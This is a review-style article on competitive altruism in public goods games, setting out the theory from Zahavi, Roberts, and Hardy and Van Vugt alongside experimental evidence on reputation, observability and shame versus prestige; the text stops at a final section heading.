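# Competitive altruism as a motive for contributing to public goods

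## The public goods game and the puzzle of giving

Competitive altruism is the hypothesis that people give partly so that others see them as more generous than their peers, or at least no less generous, because a good reputation brings benefits such as partners, status or help. Researchers have applied it mainly to public goods. A public good costs its providers but benefits every member of a group, including those who did not help provide it.

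*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) uses an orderly queue as an everyday example of a public goods problem. Everyone in the queue benefits from the order and helps maintain it by waiting their turn. Anyone could save time by pushing in while the others stand still, but if everyone pushes, people are served no sooner on average and the wait is more unpleasant for all.

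The person who pushes in is free riding, which means taking the benefit of a public good while contributing little or nothing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Free Rider Problem* sets out the reasoning. If the others produce the good, I enjoy it without contributing. If they don't, my small contribution won't be enough to produce it. Either way, I do better by keeping what I have. When enough people reason like this, each of them ends up worse off than if all had contributed. If nobody contributes, then strictly speaking nobody is free riding, because there is no good to benefit from.

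### The standard game

Economists bring this situation into the laboratory with the public goods game. Each of n players receives an endowment of e tokens, which the experimenter later exchanges for money. The players decide simultaneously how much to put into a common pot, and each contribution c can be anything from nothing to the whole endowment. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a number M and divides the result equally among all n players, including those who put in nothing. A player's earnings u are then

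u = e − c + (M/n) × (sum of all contributions)

The sum includes the player's own contribution, so a player gets back M/n of a token for each one they put in the pot. Economists call M/n the marginal per capita return.

The dilemma exists when 1 < M < n. Because M is greater than 1, each token contributed raises the group's total earnings by M − 1, so the group earns most when everybody gives everything. But because M is less than n, the same token lowers the giver's own earnings by 1 − M/n, so each player earns most by giving nothing. There is no conflict outside this range. If M is below 1, contributions reduce the group's total earnings and nobody has a reason to make them. If M is above n, contributors get back more than they put in.

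In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, four players have 20 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6, so each token given returns 0.4 to every player, including the giver. If all four give everything, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each player earns 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the pot of 60 grows to 96 and each player receives 24. The three givers earn only that amount, while the free rider also keeps the original 20 tokens and earns 44.

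The table shows one player's earnings from giving all 20 tokens or none, according to how many of the other three give everything.

| Others who give all 20 | Earnings from giving 20 | Earnings from giving 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

Keeping the tokens pays 12 more in every row. Game theorists call a choice dominant when it is better whatever the others do. A player who cares only about their own earnings therefore doesn't need to guess how the others will play.

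The laboratory game is a deliberately hard case, because giving is never in a player's self-interest, measured in tokens. Real public goods are not always like this. The *Free Rider Problem* article gives the example of policing. A person may prefer not to pay towards a police force that millions of others support, yet find it worthwhile to join a local vigilante group where there is no police force.

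### What people do

If players wanted only money and understood the rules, contributions would start at zero and stay there. In practice, people usually contribute a good deal at first and less as the rounds go by. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) pooled 237 published games with 17,940 participants. Contributions averaged 49% of the endowment in the first round and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. At that pace, a ten-round game would end at about 27%.

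Contributions can fall further in single experiments. Fehr and Gächter ran ten rounds with the parameters of the worked example. When a computer reshuffled the groups every round, players gave an average of 3.7 of their 20 tokens over the whole game and 1.9 in the last round, when 75% of them gave nothing. Players in groups that stayed together gave somewhat more, averaging 7.5 tokens over the whole game and 3.2 in the last round. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, used the same parameters with 616 participants in Switzerland. Contributions began at just under half the endowment and nine rounds later had fallen to between 18% and 34%, depending on what feedback the players saw.

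Contributions seldom fall all the way to zero, as Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) note in *The stability of conditional cooperation*. *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* shows this better than ten-round experiments do, because its participants played an unusually long run of 27 one-shot games. The average contribution dropped from 6.53 tokens to 1.64 by the ninth game, and then only to 1.07 by the last. The median was zero from the third game on, but 21% of the participants were still contributing at the end, even though they had played long enough to notice that it cost them money.

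The starting level of about half varies more between games than the pooled figure suggests. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds, whether players could chat, and whether the money began in the player's own account or in the common fund. In games where players could not punish one another, contributions averaged 73% of the endowment. Any single percentage therefore reflects the set-up of the game at least as much as human generosity. The finding that people give early on and then give less is more robust than any particular level of giving.

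Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, called the decline a "lingering puzzle", and researchers still disagree over whether it comes from players learning which choice earns more or from cooperators who give up when others give less. The early giving is just as hard for competitive altruism to explain, because Fehr and Gächter designed their experiment to rule reputation out. Players never learned who the others in their group were, and in the games without punishment they saw only the group's total contribution, so a generous player could not become known as one. Players still gave, so anyone who attributes that giving to reputation has to argue that they brought the habit into the laboratory from places where reputation does matter.

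### Reciprocity, reputation and the choice of partners

Between two people, a simpler mechanism, direct reciprocity, can explain much of the cooperation. You help someone who has helped you, or whom you expect to help you in return. This works because each person can direct their response at the other. If you stop helping me, I can stop helping you without harming anyone else.

In a public goods game, a player cannot withhold contributions from a free rider alone. Suppose that three of the four players in the worked example give everything, and one of them, annoyed at the free rider, stops. The free rider loses 8 tokens, falling from 44 to 36, but the two players who are still giving also lose 8 each, falling from 24 to 16. The player who stopped gains 12. To the others, this reprisal looks just like more free riding, and they may well respond by withholding contributions too. Fehr and Gächter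 note that in their own game, without a means of punishing individuals, a cooperator can respond to a free rider only by ceasing to cooperate too.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. The *Free Rider Problem* article quotes a passage from David Hume's *Treatise* (1739–40) on this point. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, since each knows that the whole project will collapse if he fails to do his part. A thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. One person's refusal changes almost nothing in a group that large, so the threat of losing everybody else's cooperation has no force. It is also harder to keep track of people in a large group, and reciprocity ordinarily requires individuals to recognise one another, though Okasha (2013), in *Notes to Biological Altruism*, allows an exception for creatures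 that only ever deal with one or a few others.

Experiments give mixed support to Hume's view that larger groups cooperate less. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* cites some studies that find less cooperation in larger groups, some that find more, and some that find no relation. The results differ partly because experimenters hold different incentives fixed as the group grows. If M stays at 1.6 while the group grows from four players to forty, the giver's return on a token falls from 0.4 to 0.04, so giving costs the giver much more. If M/n stays fixed instead, M has to rise with the group, so each contribution produces a larger total benefit.

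Self-interest alone also gives players little reason for direct reciprocity when everyone knows which round is last. Fehr and Gächter told their players that the game would last exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, contributing cannot win anyone's future cooperation, so a purely self-interested player keeps everything. Players who foresee this have no future cooperation to protect in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. Real players plainly do not reason all the way back, since they start by contributing about half of their money.

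Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to each round, in which players saw each person's contribution and could pay to reduce a particular person's earnings. Average contributions in the last round were then 12.3 tokens in the reshuffled groups and 18.2 in the fixed ones, compared with 1.9 and 3.2 without punishment. But punishment is expensive, because a fine costs both the person who imposes it and the person who receives it. In Alsobay and colleagues' first wave of games, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered groups' average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes fully.

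Reputation offers another way to treat contributors and free riders differently. A person's reputation is what others believe about them based on past conduct they have seen or heard about. It can benefit that person in two ways. The first is indirect reciprocity, in which people help someone because that person has helped others. Neighbours may lend tools to a villager who worked hard on the common drain, even if he has never done them a favour. The second is partner choice, in which people decide whom to interact with and can prefer generous partners. The free rider loses out because nobody asks him to join the next venture. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, describes people as using what they know of others' past moral behaviour in this way, and cites an estimate that 60 to 70% of conversation goes on gossip and "reputation management". Such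 information is not scarce, even if the true share is much lower.

Both routes give the contributor a private return on a gift that benefits everyone. In the worked example, giving everything leaves a player with 12 fewer tokens than keeping everything. If the resulting reputation is worth more than 12 tokens in later dealings, giving is profitable, even though the payoffs inside the game are unchanged. In general, a contribution c is profitable when the later benefit exceeds c × (1 − M/n).

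The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Biological Altruism* uses a small model to show how much can depend on who meets whom. Organisms interact in pairs and receive payoffs in expected offspring. Two altruists get 11 each, and two selfish organisms get 5 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish organism gets 20 and the altruist gets nothing. If half the population are altruists and pairs form at random, altruists average 5.5 and selfish organisms 12.5, so natural selection removes the altruists. With the same equal numbers, altruists do better than selfish organisms if more than about 77% of their partners are altruists. Altruists can end up paired mostly with each other when relatives live close together and, in principle, when organisms choose partners by reputation. Occasionally preferring altruistic partners would not be enough to reach the threshold in this example.

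### Function and motive

People arguing about generosity often confuse how many offspring someone leaves, how many tokens they earn in a game, and what they intend. The evolutionary function of a disposition is the benefit that explains why it spread. A motive is what a person wants in acting. The two can differ, as when people eat because they are hungry or like the food, and rarely in order to leave more descendants.

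O'Connor explains why evolutionary models cannot settle questions about motive on their own. Selection acts on behaviour, and an organism's inner organisation matters only through the behaviour it produces. A model may show that altruistic behaviour spreads under certain conditions, but any psychological trait that causes the behaviour would fit the model equally well. Three players might each put 20 tokens into the pot for different reasons: one likes helping, another would feel guilty about holding back, and the third hopes to be invited to join a better group. The same reputational benefits could have favoured all three dispositions. Evidence that generous people attract more partners is therefore evidence about the function of generosity, and it leaves open whether any of them gave in order to attract partners. To find out about motive, researchers have to vary what people believe they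 stand to gain, or find some other way of identifying their aims.

The word "altruism" has the same two uses. In biology, as the *Biological Altruism* article explains, an organism behaves altruistically when it benefits others while reducing its own expected number of offspring, whatever its intentions. Examples are a vervet monkey whose alarm call draws the predator's attention to itself and a sterile worker ant that spends its life caring for the queen's offspring. In everyday speech, an act is altruistic only if the person means to help somebody else. A contribution in the public goods game is costly by design, because it lowers the giver's earnings in that round and raises those of the others, although losing tokens is not the same as losing offspring. The giver may or may not have meant to help the others. In "competitive altruism", the word refers to the costly act and leaves open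 whether giving for the sake of reputation is altruistic in the everyday sense.

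## What competitive altruism claims

The idea that animals compete to be generous comes from the biologist Amotz Zahavi, who studied Arabian babblers, birds that live and breed in groups. Hardy (2007) summarises Zahavi's observations in *Nice Guys Finish First*, a doctoral thesis on competitive altruism. Babblers stand guard for the group, feed birds they aren't related to, help at one another's nests and mob predators. They also compete to do this work. A dominant bird that finds a subordinate on guard drives it off and takes over, and babblers try to force food on unrelated birds that don't want it. If they helped only in the hope of repayment, each bird should instead try to enjoy the benefits and leave the work to others.

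Zahavi concluded that the helping was a display. In 1975 he had proposed the handicap principle, which holds that signals are reliable because they are a wasteful burden on the signaller. A peacock's tail, for example, is hard to grow and makes the bird easier to catch, so only a peacock in good condition can carry a large one. By the same reasoning, a babbler that gives away food and spends its time on guard shows that it is in good enough condition to do so, and gains what Zahavi called social prestige. *The Handicap Principle: how an erroneous hypothesis became a scientific principle*, a critical history, traces how he extended the idea to all advertising by animals, to communication between species and between cells, and to human altruism, language and art. Hardy reports the common complaint that Zahavi relied on anecdotes from the field and offered neither formal models nor experiments.

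### Roberts's argument

Gilbert Roberts named competitive altruism in a 1998 paper, *Competitive altruism: from reciprocity to the handicap principle*. He chose the term as a counterpart to "reciprocal altruism", biologists' name for direct reciprocity. He wanted to explain kinds of helping that reciprocity cannot explain.

The argument for competitive altruism starts from the fact that individuals differ in generosity. If they were all equally generous, nobody would have a reason to choose one partner over another. Because they differ, anyone who is free to choose will prefer a generous partner, and will look at how the candidates have treated others. Generous individuals can't pair up with everyone who wants them, so they can be choosy too, and they tend to end up with each other. Stingy individuals are left with one another or with nobody. Helping someone who will never return the favour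 can therefore benefit the helper, as long as potential partners find out about it. And since those partners are comparing candidates, an individual has to give more than the other candidates do, however much that is.

Roberts used preening as an example. A bird can't reach the parasites on its own neck, so it needs another bird to remove them. In a flock it has many potential preeners to choose from. If it accepts preening without giving any, the others will pair up without it.

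*The benefits of being seen to help others* (Roberts, Raihani and colleagues, 2021) restated the theory and explained how it differs from Zahavi's. Zahavi's babblers compete for prestige, whereas Roberts's individuals compete to be chosen for partnerships that benefit both sides. An individual first helps others at a loss, then recovers the loss through a relationship with a partner who chose that individual because of the help. The partner doesn't have to reciprocate, since it also gains from the relationship.

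In the 1998 paper, Roberts connected altruism to the handicap principle by asking whether it might be a signal of quality. He suggested that helpful acts would make unusually effective signals because they benefit whoever receives them. When a male bird brings food to a female during courtship, she learns that he is good at finding food and also gets a meal, whereas a peacock's tail display doesn't feed the peahen.

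All of this depends on past helping predicting future helping, as Roberts and colleagues acknowledge. They think that assumption is reasonable if the help reflects something stable, such as physical ability, or if people would lose something by changing their behaviour. It is less obviously reasonable when the help is money, because someone who gives in order to be chosen might well stop once chosen, and a partner who expects this has less reason to be impressed.

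### Hardy and Van Vugt's four conditions

The psychologists Charlotte Hardy and Mark Van Vugt tested the idea in the laboratory with public goods games. In *Nice guys finish first* (2006), they defined competitive altruism as the process by which people try to outcompete each other in generosity. They thought public goods were especially suitable for displaying generosity because contributors give something up, everyone who benefits from the good has a reason to take an interest, and onlookers can easily compare contributors. Van Vugt, Roberts and Hardy then brought the biological and psychological work together in *Competitive altruism* (2007). They argued that people once needed allies outside the family to deal with threats to the group, which favoured those with a reputation for altruism.

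Hardy and Van Vugt set four conditions for competitive altruism to emerge:

- The behaviour must be costly to the person who performs it. If anyone could do it for nothing, it wouldn't help observers to tell generous people from the rest.
- Others must be able to observe it easily, and to tell who did it.
- It must be a reliable indicator of some underlying trait, such as wealth, health or intelligence.
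- It must benefit the giver in the long run, for example through status or through being chosen as a partner.

The observability condition means that large groups can encourage contributions in a way they can't in theories of direct reciprocity. Hume's thousand neighbours have little influence over one another's contributions, but Hardy points out that a larger group is also a larger audience. Experiments on emergencies seem to contradict her, because bystanders are less likely to help when many others are present. She replies that the helpers in those experiments were not identifiable. This is a fair reply, but it means that size alone won't produce generosity, since people can also go unnoticed in a large group.

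The condition about underlying traits is harder to satisfy in a standard public goods game. Every player starts with the same endowment, so a large contribution cannot show that the giver has more tokens than the others. It may show that the giver is willing to part with them or needs them less. According to Hardy, the evidence that altruism indicates personal qualities is mostly correlational and indirect.

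### From a contribution to a competition

In *Cooperation through competition*, Van Vugt and Hardy (2009) explained how these conditions are supposed to lead to competition. When people can choose their allies, they may prefer those with a reputation for generosity, which pressures everyone to appear generous, or at least more generous than others.

For example, a villager gives up a day's work to clear the common drain, and his neighbours see him do it. They conclude that he is generous, or at any rate hard-working, and invite him to join their next venture. The other villagers notice that he was invited. When the drain next needs clearing, they try to do as much as he did, or more.

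The process can fail at any of these points. The neighbours may be away that day, or they may see him and decide he is showing off. Roberts and colleagues cite evidence that some people avoid helping in public or conceal their good deeds, and suggest that ostentatious generosity can look like a strategy. The neighbours may also think well of him without ever inviting him to anything. Or they may invite everyone who turned up, which gives the other villagers a reason to turn up but not to outwork him. An experiment that finds that people contribute more in public therefore supports only part of the account.

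### Repayment or signal

Hardy and Van Vugt offered two explanations of why people would reward a generous person and did not choose between them. A manuscript version of their work, *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas*, had relied on signalling alone.

One explanation, indirect reciprocity, treats giving as an investment in social standing that others later repay. Hardy and Van Vugt suggest that a group may give helpful people status to keep benefiting from their presence. This account doesn't require helpers to have any special quality, so it could work even in a group of identical people, provided they helped those who had helped others.

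The other answer treats giving as an honest signal of a quality that the giver already has. In Hardy and Van Vugt's example, a person who earns £100 can give away £50 and keep £50. Someone who earns £40 cannot make the same gift, so the gift reveals something about the giver's income. Observers then prefer the richer person as an ally or a mate out of self-interest, not to repay the £50. Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, proposed that public generosity could signal a willingness to cooperate as well as resources or abilities.

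In both cases the giver loses something now and gains later, which is one reason researchers have often confused the two. The table adapts a comparison by Roberts and colleagues, who pair signalling with the choice of partners.

| | Investment that others repay | Signal to potential partners |
|---|---|---|
| Must the gift benefit someone? | Yes | No |
| Must people differ in quality or intentions? | No | Yes |
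| What do others respond to? | What the giver has done | What the giver is likely to be worth in future |
| Does it cost others something to reward the giver? | Yes | No |
| Do gifts escalate? | No | Yes |

Wasted gifts offer one way to tell the accounts apart. If people reciprocate help, a gift that helps nobody brings the giver nothing in return, but if they read gifts as signals, it can still reveal wealth or kindness. Van Vugt and Hardy argue that it may reveal more than a useful gift, because a person who gives to a useful public good also benefits from it and may be acting selfishly. They mention that after the Asian tsunami, people went on donating even after Médecins Sans Frontières announced that it could not use any more money. Their own experiments also found that players whose decisions would be public gave to a fund that could not benefit from the money. The test is not decisive,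 though, because observers might want to reciprocate good intentions even when nothing comes of them, in which case a wasted gift would benefit the giver under either account.

The accounts also differ on who should receive help. Indirect reciprocity works only if people help those who have helped others and refuse those who have not. A signaller can help anyone, because the gift displays the same quality whoever receives it. Roberts and colleagues argue from this that indirect reciprocity cannot explain gifts to charity, whose recipients have had no chance to help anyone. A contribution to a public good is also indiscriminate, because free riders benefit from it.

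The two accounts also differ in what they predict if everyone in the village already knows everyone else's income. The neighbours would then learn nothing new from a gift that served only to reveal income, so under the signalling account they would have no reason to reward it. Under the investment account they would reward it as before, because it would help just as much.

The last row of the table needs a qualification. Roberts and colleagues expect no escalation from indirect reciprocity, since a community can repay every helper. But the groups Hardy and Van Vugt studied repaid helpers with status, and not everyone can have high status. When the reward is a place in a ranking, people have a reason to give more than others even if giving signals nothing about them.

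### A weak form and a strong form

Researchers use "competitive altruism" for two claims. The weaker claim is that people give more when their reputation is at stake. The much stronger claim is that they escalate their giving to outdo one another. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, meant the stronger claim when they described people competing to be known as the "best Samaritan" on the block.

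The four-player game with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6 shows the difference between seeking a reputation for generosity and competing to be the most generous. Each token given costs the giver 0.6 of a token. Suppose that anyone who gives at least 10 tokens gains a reputation that later earns them an extra 15. Giving 10 costs 6, so it is worth doing, but an eleventh token would add nothing to the reward, and all four players can stop at 10. Now suppose that only the most generous player earns the 15. Giving 11 when the others give 10 costs 6.6 and earns the 15. Each of the others then has a reason to give 12, and contributions can keep rising until players reach 20 or drop out.

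Hardy and Van Vugt define competitive altruism in the strong form, but none of their four conditions involves rivals. All four could hold in a village where people give a respectable amount and no more. Several of their predictions also fit the weak form, including the central one that contributions rise when they become public. Their prediction that the highest contributors gain the most status is closer to the strong form because it concerns rank. But people may reward whoever gives most even when none of the givers was trying to come first.

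To support the strong form, researchers need to show that people respond to what their rivals give by trying to exceed it. Matching isn't enough, because a person who only wants to avoid looking mean can stop at what the others give. Conditional cooperators also contribute more when others do, or when they expect others to, and they may do so without an audience.

Hardy's thesis contains two bolder predictions that fit the strong form better. People should be eager to point out the selfishness of others, because a rival's loss of reputation helps them as much as a gain in their own. They should also refuse help, because accepting it lowers their standing relative to the helper. She had only anecdotes from the news for the first prediction, but for the second she cited experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses.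 Among the Au and Gnau of Melanesia, many proposers offered more than half, and many recipients rejected those offers. Hardy says this fits a culture in which a large gift is a bid for dominance, but the evidence comes from societies where competitive gift-giving was already an established custom.

Current terminology doesn't always distinguish the two forms. Roberts and colleagues now call the general process "reputation-based partner choice" and the escalation "competitive helping". *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* treats both terms as synonyms for competitive altruism.

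### What the giver wants

Either form can be a claim about evolutionary function or about motive. In the strong form, the claim about function is that a disposition to give generously spread because those who gave more than their rivals won better partners. The claim about motive is that people give because they want to outdo their rivals.

Hardy and Van Vugt intended competitive altruism as a claim about evolutionary function. They wrote in a footnote that people need not be aware of the long-term benefits, and that empathy, guilt or other motives may prompt a particular act. They argued that an altruistic trait could evolve only if it ultimately contributed to reproductive success. However, their definition describes people as attempting to outcompete each other, which sounds much more like a motive.

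Some psychologists now study competitive altruism as a motive. Fisher, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Kill them with kindness*, developed a questionnaire on it and gave it to 103 heterosexual women aged 18 to 45. Women with higher scores tended to be more Machiavellian, meaning readier to manipulate others for their own ends, and less agreeable. The women reported using strategic kindness more towards other women than towards men. Answers like these can show that some people knowingly use generosity to compete, but not how much everyday giving has that aim or whether competition for partners is what made people generous in the first place.

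## What happens when contributions are made public

In their first study, Hardy and Van Vugt tested their prediction that people contribute more when their contributions are public. Sixty-six students, with an average age of nearly 17, played a public goods game in groups of three. Each student had 100 pence and the multiplier was 2, so a penny given returned two thirds of a penny to the giver. To limit the expense, the researchers paid only the ten highest earners.

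After the first round, 11 of the 22 groups received a sheet showing what each member had given. All the students then answered questions about each member's influence and standing, and chose a leader to organise contributions in a future task. Finally, they played a second round.

| | Public groups | Private groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, round 1 | 58.7p | 56.6p |
| Average contribution, round 2 | 68.2p | 57.2p |
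| Correlation between giving and status | .60 | −.13 |
| Groups' highest giver chosen as leader | 82% | 36% |

Publicity appears to have raised contributions, and generous students appear to have gained status. Hardy adds that how much students gave was unrelated to how much the others liked them, which suggests that the high status ratings did not just reflect general goodwill.

The status result is less impressive than it looks. In the private groups, nobody knew who had given what, so giving could hardly have affected the ratings. In the public groups, two of the six status questions were about how able and how effective each member was at earning money for the group, and a student could answer both by looking at the sheet. It also makes sense to choose the highest giver to organise future contributions, whether or not you admire them.

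The highest giver in each group earned 146 pence on average, compared with 166 for the others. The highest giver necessarily earns less in this game because everyone gets the same share of the fund.

A more serious problem is that the sheet both exposed each student's contribution and told them what the other two had given. A conditional cooperator who gave 40 pence and found that the others had given 70 might give 60 next time out of fairness, even if nobody would know. The public and private groups gave almost the same amount in the first round, and the increase came only after the sheets went out, so conditional cooperation could explain it as well as concern for reputation could.

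Contributions usually fall when players learn how much their group gave, as they did in Fehr and Gächter's ten-round games, so an increase favours the reputational reading. But the increase here comes from a single repetition in 11 groups. Hardy and Van Vugt also analysed the 66 students as separate cases, although the second decision of each student in the public condition may have depended on what two others had done. A cleaner experiment would show all groups the three amounts but identify the givers in only half of them.

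### Restraint, sacrifice and rank

Hardy and Van Vugt's second study used a different dilemma, in which generosity meant taking little. In each of 50 groups, three university students could take money from a common pool of 500 pence, but if they took more than 500 between them, nobody got anything. The average amount taken fell from 142 pence to 126 after members saw one another's decisions. This is weak evidence about the effect of visibility, because there were no private groups for comparison. Members of a group that had overshot the limit also had a selfish reason to take less the next time.

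The study is more informative about how people treat restraint. On a seven-point scale, the member who took least received an average status rating of 5.2, the middle member 4.6 and the one who took most 3.9. Students also preferred the most restrained member as a partner for a further task. The correlation between the amount taken and status was −.65 in Hardy's thesis, which contains the published version of the study, and −.75 in the earlier manuscript.

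Hardy doubts that students wanted a generous partner because such a person would be easy to exploit, since selfish students showed no stronger preference for the generous partner than unselfish students did.

In the published third study, Hardy and Van Vugt tested whether a greater sacrifice earns more status. Thirty-seven students watched what they believed were four other people playing a public goods game, but a computer controlled all four. Each student then had £5 to divide with one of the players, who had no say in the division.

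| Player's endowment | Contribution | Average status rating | Average sum later received |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | £5 | 8.1 | £2.13 |
| £10 | £5 | 6.0 | £1.52 |
| £5 | £1 | 3.9 | £0.77 |
| £10 | £1 | 2.7 | £0.29 |

The students knew how much each player had started with and believed chance had decided it. They could therefore learn nothing about a player's wealth from a contribution, but they still rewarded contributions, and they gave a larger reward for a £5 contribution when it was all the player had. This counts against the idea that observers value gifts only as evidence of resources. The students may have seen the contributions as evidence of a generous character, or wanted to repay them.

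The sums don't support Hardy's conclusion that the generous players ended up better off than the selfish ones. The player who gave away all of a £5 endowment kept £4 less than the player who gave £1, and later received only £1.36 more. It would take three such rewards to close the gap. The experiment provided only one, though a good reputation may well bring several in everyday life.

Status might also make people generous, which would produce the same correlation. Hardy tested this in an experiment that was the third study in the manuscript but does not appear in the published article. She randomly assigned 57 students to be either the coordinator of a group or an ordinary member. In each of six rounds, they could give 300 pence or keep it. Coordinators gave 81% of the time and ordinary members 65%, and the difference emerged in the later rounds.

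Hardy explains this as people of high rank giving to protect their rank. But the coordinators also had to report the group's results, and may have given because they felt responsible for them. In a follow-up with 40 students and imaginary money, the students whom the experimenters named as leaders did not at first give more than the followers.

Public generosity does not always improve a person's image. Livingston, a researcher interviewed in Kellogg Insight's *Nice Guys Finish Last*, argues that it raises prestige but makes a person look less dominant, which is a disadvantage in competitive settings. *Virtue Discounting* reports experiments with 8,969 participants, in which observers gave people who acted well in public an average rating of 72 for virtue and people who did so in private 82. A person who gives secretly gets that higher rating only if somebody finds out, so giving in public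 may still do more for their reputation.

### How much an audience matters

Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, pooled 134 results from 117 papers on donations, volunteering, voting and economic games. The average correlation between being observable and helpful behaviour was .14, with a 95% confidence interval from .11 to .18. This is a small effect, accounting for about 2% of the variation in behaviour.

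The effect varied widely between experiments. The spread that Bradley and colleagues report suggests that the true effect in most settings lies between about −.2 and .45, so an audience may reduce generosity in some places and raise it considerably in others. Several features of the experiments were associated with larger effects.

| Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|
| An outsider watched: .35 | Nobody actually watched: .10 |
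| The game was repeated: .27 | The game was played once: .11 |
| The game was a social dilemma, such as a public goods game: .25 | The game involved bargaining, usually between two people: .12 |
| The decision could affect how others treated the participant later: .25 | It could not: .12 |
| The experiment took place in a laboratory: .17 | It took place elsewhere: .08 |

Repetition and later consequences have the effects one would expect if people were looking after their reputations. In a repeated game, a player has time to build a reputation and benefit from it. However, when Bradley and colleagues considered the features together, only repetition still made a clear difference. Experiments with one of these features often have others, which makes it hard to say which one matters.

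The large effect of outsiders is harder to explain by reputation. Observers who took no part in the game had an effect of .35, against only .15 for fellow participants. Bradley and colleagues had expected fellow participants to matter most, since they could reward or punish a player. In one experiment, the observers stood directly behind the players. Bradley and colleagues suggest that such close scrutiny may itself change behaviour, or that players may worry about meeting the observer again outside the laboratory. Both explanations are tentative because there are only 12 results in this category.

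Weak hints of observation probably have very little effect. Bradley and colleagues found a correlation of .10 when participants merely had a sense of being watched, but this category included several kinds of cue. They cite another meta-analysis that found no overall effect from pictures of eyes, and *No effect of 'watching eyes'* reports an experiment that also failed to reproduce one.

Real observers don't always make a difference either. *Green when seen?*, a registered report whose plan reviewers approved before the data were collected, found no support for the idea that people conserve more in the laboratory when others can physically see them. But later reviews of fundraising list visibility among the better-supported ways to increase donations, so it is sensible to expect a modest effect that depends heavily on the setting.

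### Men, women and the sex of the observer

If generosity helps to attract a mate, contributions should depend on who is watching. Van Vugt and Iredale (2012), in *Men behaving nicely*, tested the idea that men contribute to public goods to impress women. They gave 130 students £3 each to divide between themselves and a fund shared by five players. Each student decided either alone or with an attractive man or woman about a metre away.

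Men gave an average of £2.56 in front of a woman, £1.84 in front of a man and £1.93 when alone. Women's contributions varied less, averaging £1.72 in front of a woman, £1.92 in front of a man and £2.00 when alone. Men also gave more when they found the female observer more attractive.

The contrast between the sexes is weaker than these averages suggest. Van Vugt and Iredale tested directly whether men and women responded differently to the observers, and the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. They also used the same woman and the same man as observers throughout, so the men may have been responding to something about that particular woman.

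In a second experiment, 60 men played five rounds in groups of three, with £1 to divide in each round. They saw a photograph of a man or woman who was supposedly watching from another cubicle, or had no observer. Average contributions changed as follows:

| Supposed observer | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 68p | 84p |
| Man | 65p | 57p |
| None | 54p | 34p |

This design avoids the main problem in Hardy and Van Vugt's first study because the men in all three conditions learned what the others in their group had given. A supposed female observer seems to have reversed the usual decline in contributions. But each condition had only 20 men, and the increase from 68 to 84 pence is statistically significant only under Van Vugt and Iredale's one-sided test, which checks only for a change in the predicted direction.

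They interpreted the increase as men competing for the woman's attention. But the increase could equally have come from three men who each wanted to impress her and ignored the others.

Other results don't fit the pattern neatly. In Hardy and Van Vugt's first study, publicity did not affect men more than women. Women's average contribution in the public groups rose from 53 to 66 pence, and men's from 63 to 70.

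In experiments with mixed groups of four, where players knew how many men and women were in their group, single men gave more if the group included at least one woman and another man. Women did not, and neither did men in relationships, whereas Van Vugt and Iredale had found that relationship status made no difference. Contributions in the mixed groups also declined over 20 rounds, even where single men gave more. Players saw only the group's total and could not tell which man had been generous, so the single men were not building a reputation, though they may have been responding to the presence of women out of habit.

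### Ambition or shame

People may give more in public because they want to be the top contributor or avoid being the lowest. They may also follow a norm of fair contribution more carefully when others can check, or fear that others will punish them later. The students in Hardy and Van Vugt's experiment could not fine one another during the game, but they attended the same school and could have snubbed anyone who gave little afterwards.

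A rise in average contributions does not show whether people gave more to avoid shame or to outdo others. Suppose three players privately give 80, 60 and 20 pence, an average of 53. Publicity could shame the lowest giver into giving 50, or it could prompt the middle player to give 90 to beat the leader. Only the second case is competitive altruism in the strong sense, but the average rises to 63 in both.

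Naming only some of the players is one way to separate the desire for prestige from the fear of shame. Samek and Sheremeta (2014), in *Recognizing contributors*, compared public goods games in which they identified everybody, only the highest contributors, only the lowest, or nobody. Identifying everybody raised contributions, and identifying only the lowest contributors raised them just as much. Identifying only the highest contributors did not raise them, even though it offered public distinction to anyone who gave enough. In this experiment, avoiding shame seems to have mattered much more than winning prestige.

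Their later experiment on charitable donations gave a different result. *Selective Recognition* (2015) reports that naming only the highest donors and naming only the lowest were the two most effective forms of recognition. Samek and Sheremeta argue that both create something like a tournament, in which donors compete to gain prestige or avoid disgrace. The desire for prestige can therefore increase giving in some settings, but an experiment that only makes all contributions public can't show whether it has.

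*Being watched* also points towards shame. Participants tended to make more generous choices when they believed that someone was watching them over a video link, and the increase was larger among those with more socially anxious traits. This fits a fear of disapproval, although a correlation with anxiety does not show what each person was thinking.

The visibility experiments support the weak form of competitive altruism, at least in some settings. They offer much less support for the strong form, because shame, norms or fear of punishment could raise contributions just as well as rivalry could.

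## How the choice of partners creates competition to give

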